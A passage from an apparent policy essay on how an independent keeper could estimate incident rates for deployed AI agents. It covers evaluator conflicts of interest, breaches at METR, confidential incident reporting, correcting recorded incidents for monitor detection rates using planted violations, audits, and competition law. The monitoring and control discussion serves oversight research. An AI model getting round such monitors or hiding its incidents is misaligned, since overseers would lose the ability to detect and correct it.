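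Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already run a joint business group. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

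METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models. Critics have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. A levy on all developers, paid to the organization that keeps the estimate regardless of its findings, would avoid some of these problems.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave, and neither METR's arrangement with Anthropic nor the White House accord gives evaluators that protection. The accord's six signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges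 that there are also no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

A keeper that held several developers' records would also attract thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. Even so, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March 2026. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Developers could limit the harm from a successful break-in by sending the keeper less detail.

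### Sharing centres and confidential reports

Some proposed channels for sharing incidents are better for warnings and lessons than for rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all four companies in METR's pilot, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This should help them warn one another about new ways to get round a model's restrictions. But those categories do not include agent-hours, which the keeper of the estimate needs to calculate rates.

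Banks, hospitals and power companies already share news of cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres. An AI version would collect sensitive reports from companies and governments, remove identifying details and pass on the lessons. The Future Society notes that the US government's AI Action Plan also recommends one. Trout and colleagues want long-term authorisation for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, so that such a centre can exist. A centre that already had developers' trust could also collect incident counts, although estimating a rate takes slower, more careful work than issuing a warning, which may have to go out within hours.

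Trout and colleagues also propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI engineer could use a similar system to report a near miss even if the company's lawyers would prefer not to record it.

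NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them. Voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate major incidents. To support a rate estimate, the mandatory reports would have to include exposure, which existing reporting laws do not appear to require.

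### Making honest reports worthwhile

Good monitoring can make a developer look worse because it finds more incidents, and fear of lawsuits discourages developers from keeping written records. Sales staff would also like a low figure to show customers. Punishing developers for what they report would strengthen all these motives to record and report fewer incidents. If reporting is purely mandatory, companies may file reports that satisfy the rules but from which nobody learns anything.

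The keeper could remove the penalty for good monitoring by assuming a low detection probability for any developer that has not measured its own. Suppose that developer H records 4 incidents in 5 million agent-hours (the numbers are invented):

| What the keeper knows about H's monitors | Recorded incidents | Detection probability | Published rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 20%, assumed | 4.0 |
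| They caught 40% of planted violations | 4 | 40% | 2.0 |
| H has improved them, and they now catch 80% | 8 | 80% | 2.0 |

H halves its published rate by measuring how many planted violations its monitors catch, and it loses nothing by improving the monitors. The keeper should choose the planted violations so that H can't plant easy ones. The keeper should also label the 20 percent figure as a deliberately cautious assumption and leave it out of the pooled estimate.

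Audits can catch developers that leave out incidents they know about. Suppose H's files contain 2,000 bug reports and monitor alerts that it classified as harmless, but 20 of them were incidents. An auditor who picks 150 at random has about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and one who picks 300 has about a 96 percent chance. For this to work, the auditor has to choose the sample and H has to keep the files. The auditor can also check the incident rate's denominator by comparing reported agent-hours with billing and computing records.

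Developers' fear that their incident reports will be used against them in lawsuits needs a legal remedy. A 2005 US law makes the safety analyses that hospitals send to a patient safety organisation generally inadmissible in court, while patients' medical records remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect the reports developers send to the keeper of the estimate, but not the original logs. Injured people could still prove what happened, and developers would have less reason to avoid analysing incidents. The Future Society proposes voiding confidentiality agreements that stop employees from warning the authorities about AI hazards.

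### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, because they could use the information to fix prices or divide up customers. Monthly agent-hours for each product would reveal a developer's sales and perhaps its spare capacity. The Future Society reports that concerns about competition law already discourage companies from sharing safety information. It suggests that governments create a safe harbour, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum.

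A keeper makes sharing safer because developers send their records to it instead of to one another. But even totals can reveal confidential information. If only two developers contributed, each could subtract its own agent-hours from the total and learn the other's.

Until 2023, US antitrust agencies normally did not challenge hospitals for exchanging price and wage data if an outside party ran the exchange, the data were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each statistic and none supplied more than a quarter of the data behind it. AI developers would struggle to meet the last condition because three companies hold over 80 percent of the business market, and at least one would probably supply more than a quarter of the data. The keeper could publish incident rates without totals, which would hide most of what a competitor might want.

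Developers could face greater legal risk from acting on the rate together than from calculating it. If four developers agreed to limit their combined agent-hours to 15 million a month, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict output, even if their motive was safety. Without explicit legal permission, it would be legally safer for the keeper to publish the rate and for a regulator, or each developer separately, to set the limits.

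### The minimum record

Each developer could supply one record per quarter for each model and kind of use, with customers' use, internal use and tests kept separate. The example is invented:

| Item | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, kind of use and dates | H's second model, customers' agents, July to September | Keeper and regulator |
| Exposure | 5 million agent-hours, 2 million tasks | Keeper and regulator |
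| Number of incidents under the shared definition | 6 | Keeper and regulator; the public sees the pooled rate |
| Details of each incident | Began 3 July; a monitor found it on 5 July; severity 2; 14 agents; stolen password | Other contributors, without H's name |
| Near misses | 9, with the same details | Other contributors, without H's name |
| Detection effort | Monitors covered 75% of agent-hours and caught 40 of 50 planted violations | Public |
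| Changes and corrections | New monitor on 1 August; one more incident found for May | Keeper and regulator; the public sees any revised rate |

Other developers would receive the incident details only if they contributed their own, a rule Kolt and colleagues propose to discourage free-riding. Developers would also need contracts that let their business customers report incidents, because confidentiality clauses often prevent developers and customers from seeing each other's data.

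The keeper can calculate a corrected rate from this record. If H finds no incidents in the agent-hours that its monitors don't cover, its detection probability is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent. Six incidents in 5 million agent-hours then give a rate of 6 / (0.6 × 5), or 2 per million. The keeper doesn't need transcripts, customers' names or details of how H trained the model. H would keep the transcripts and logs itself, in case an auditor picked one of the six incidents to check.
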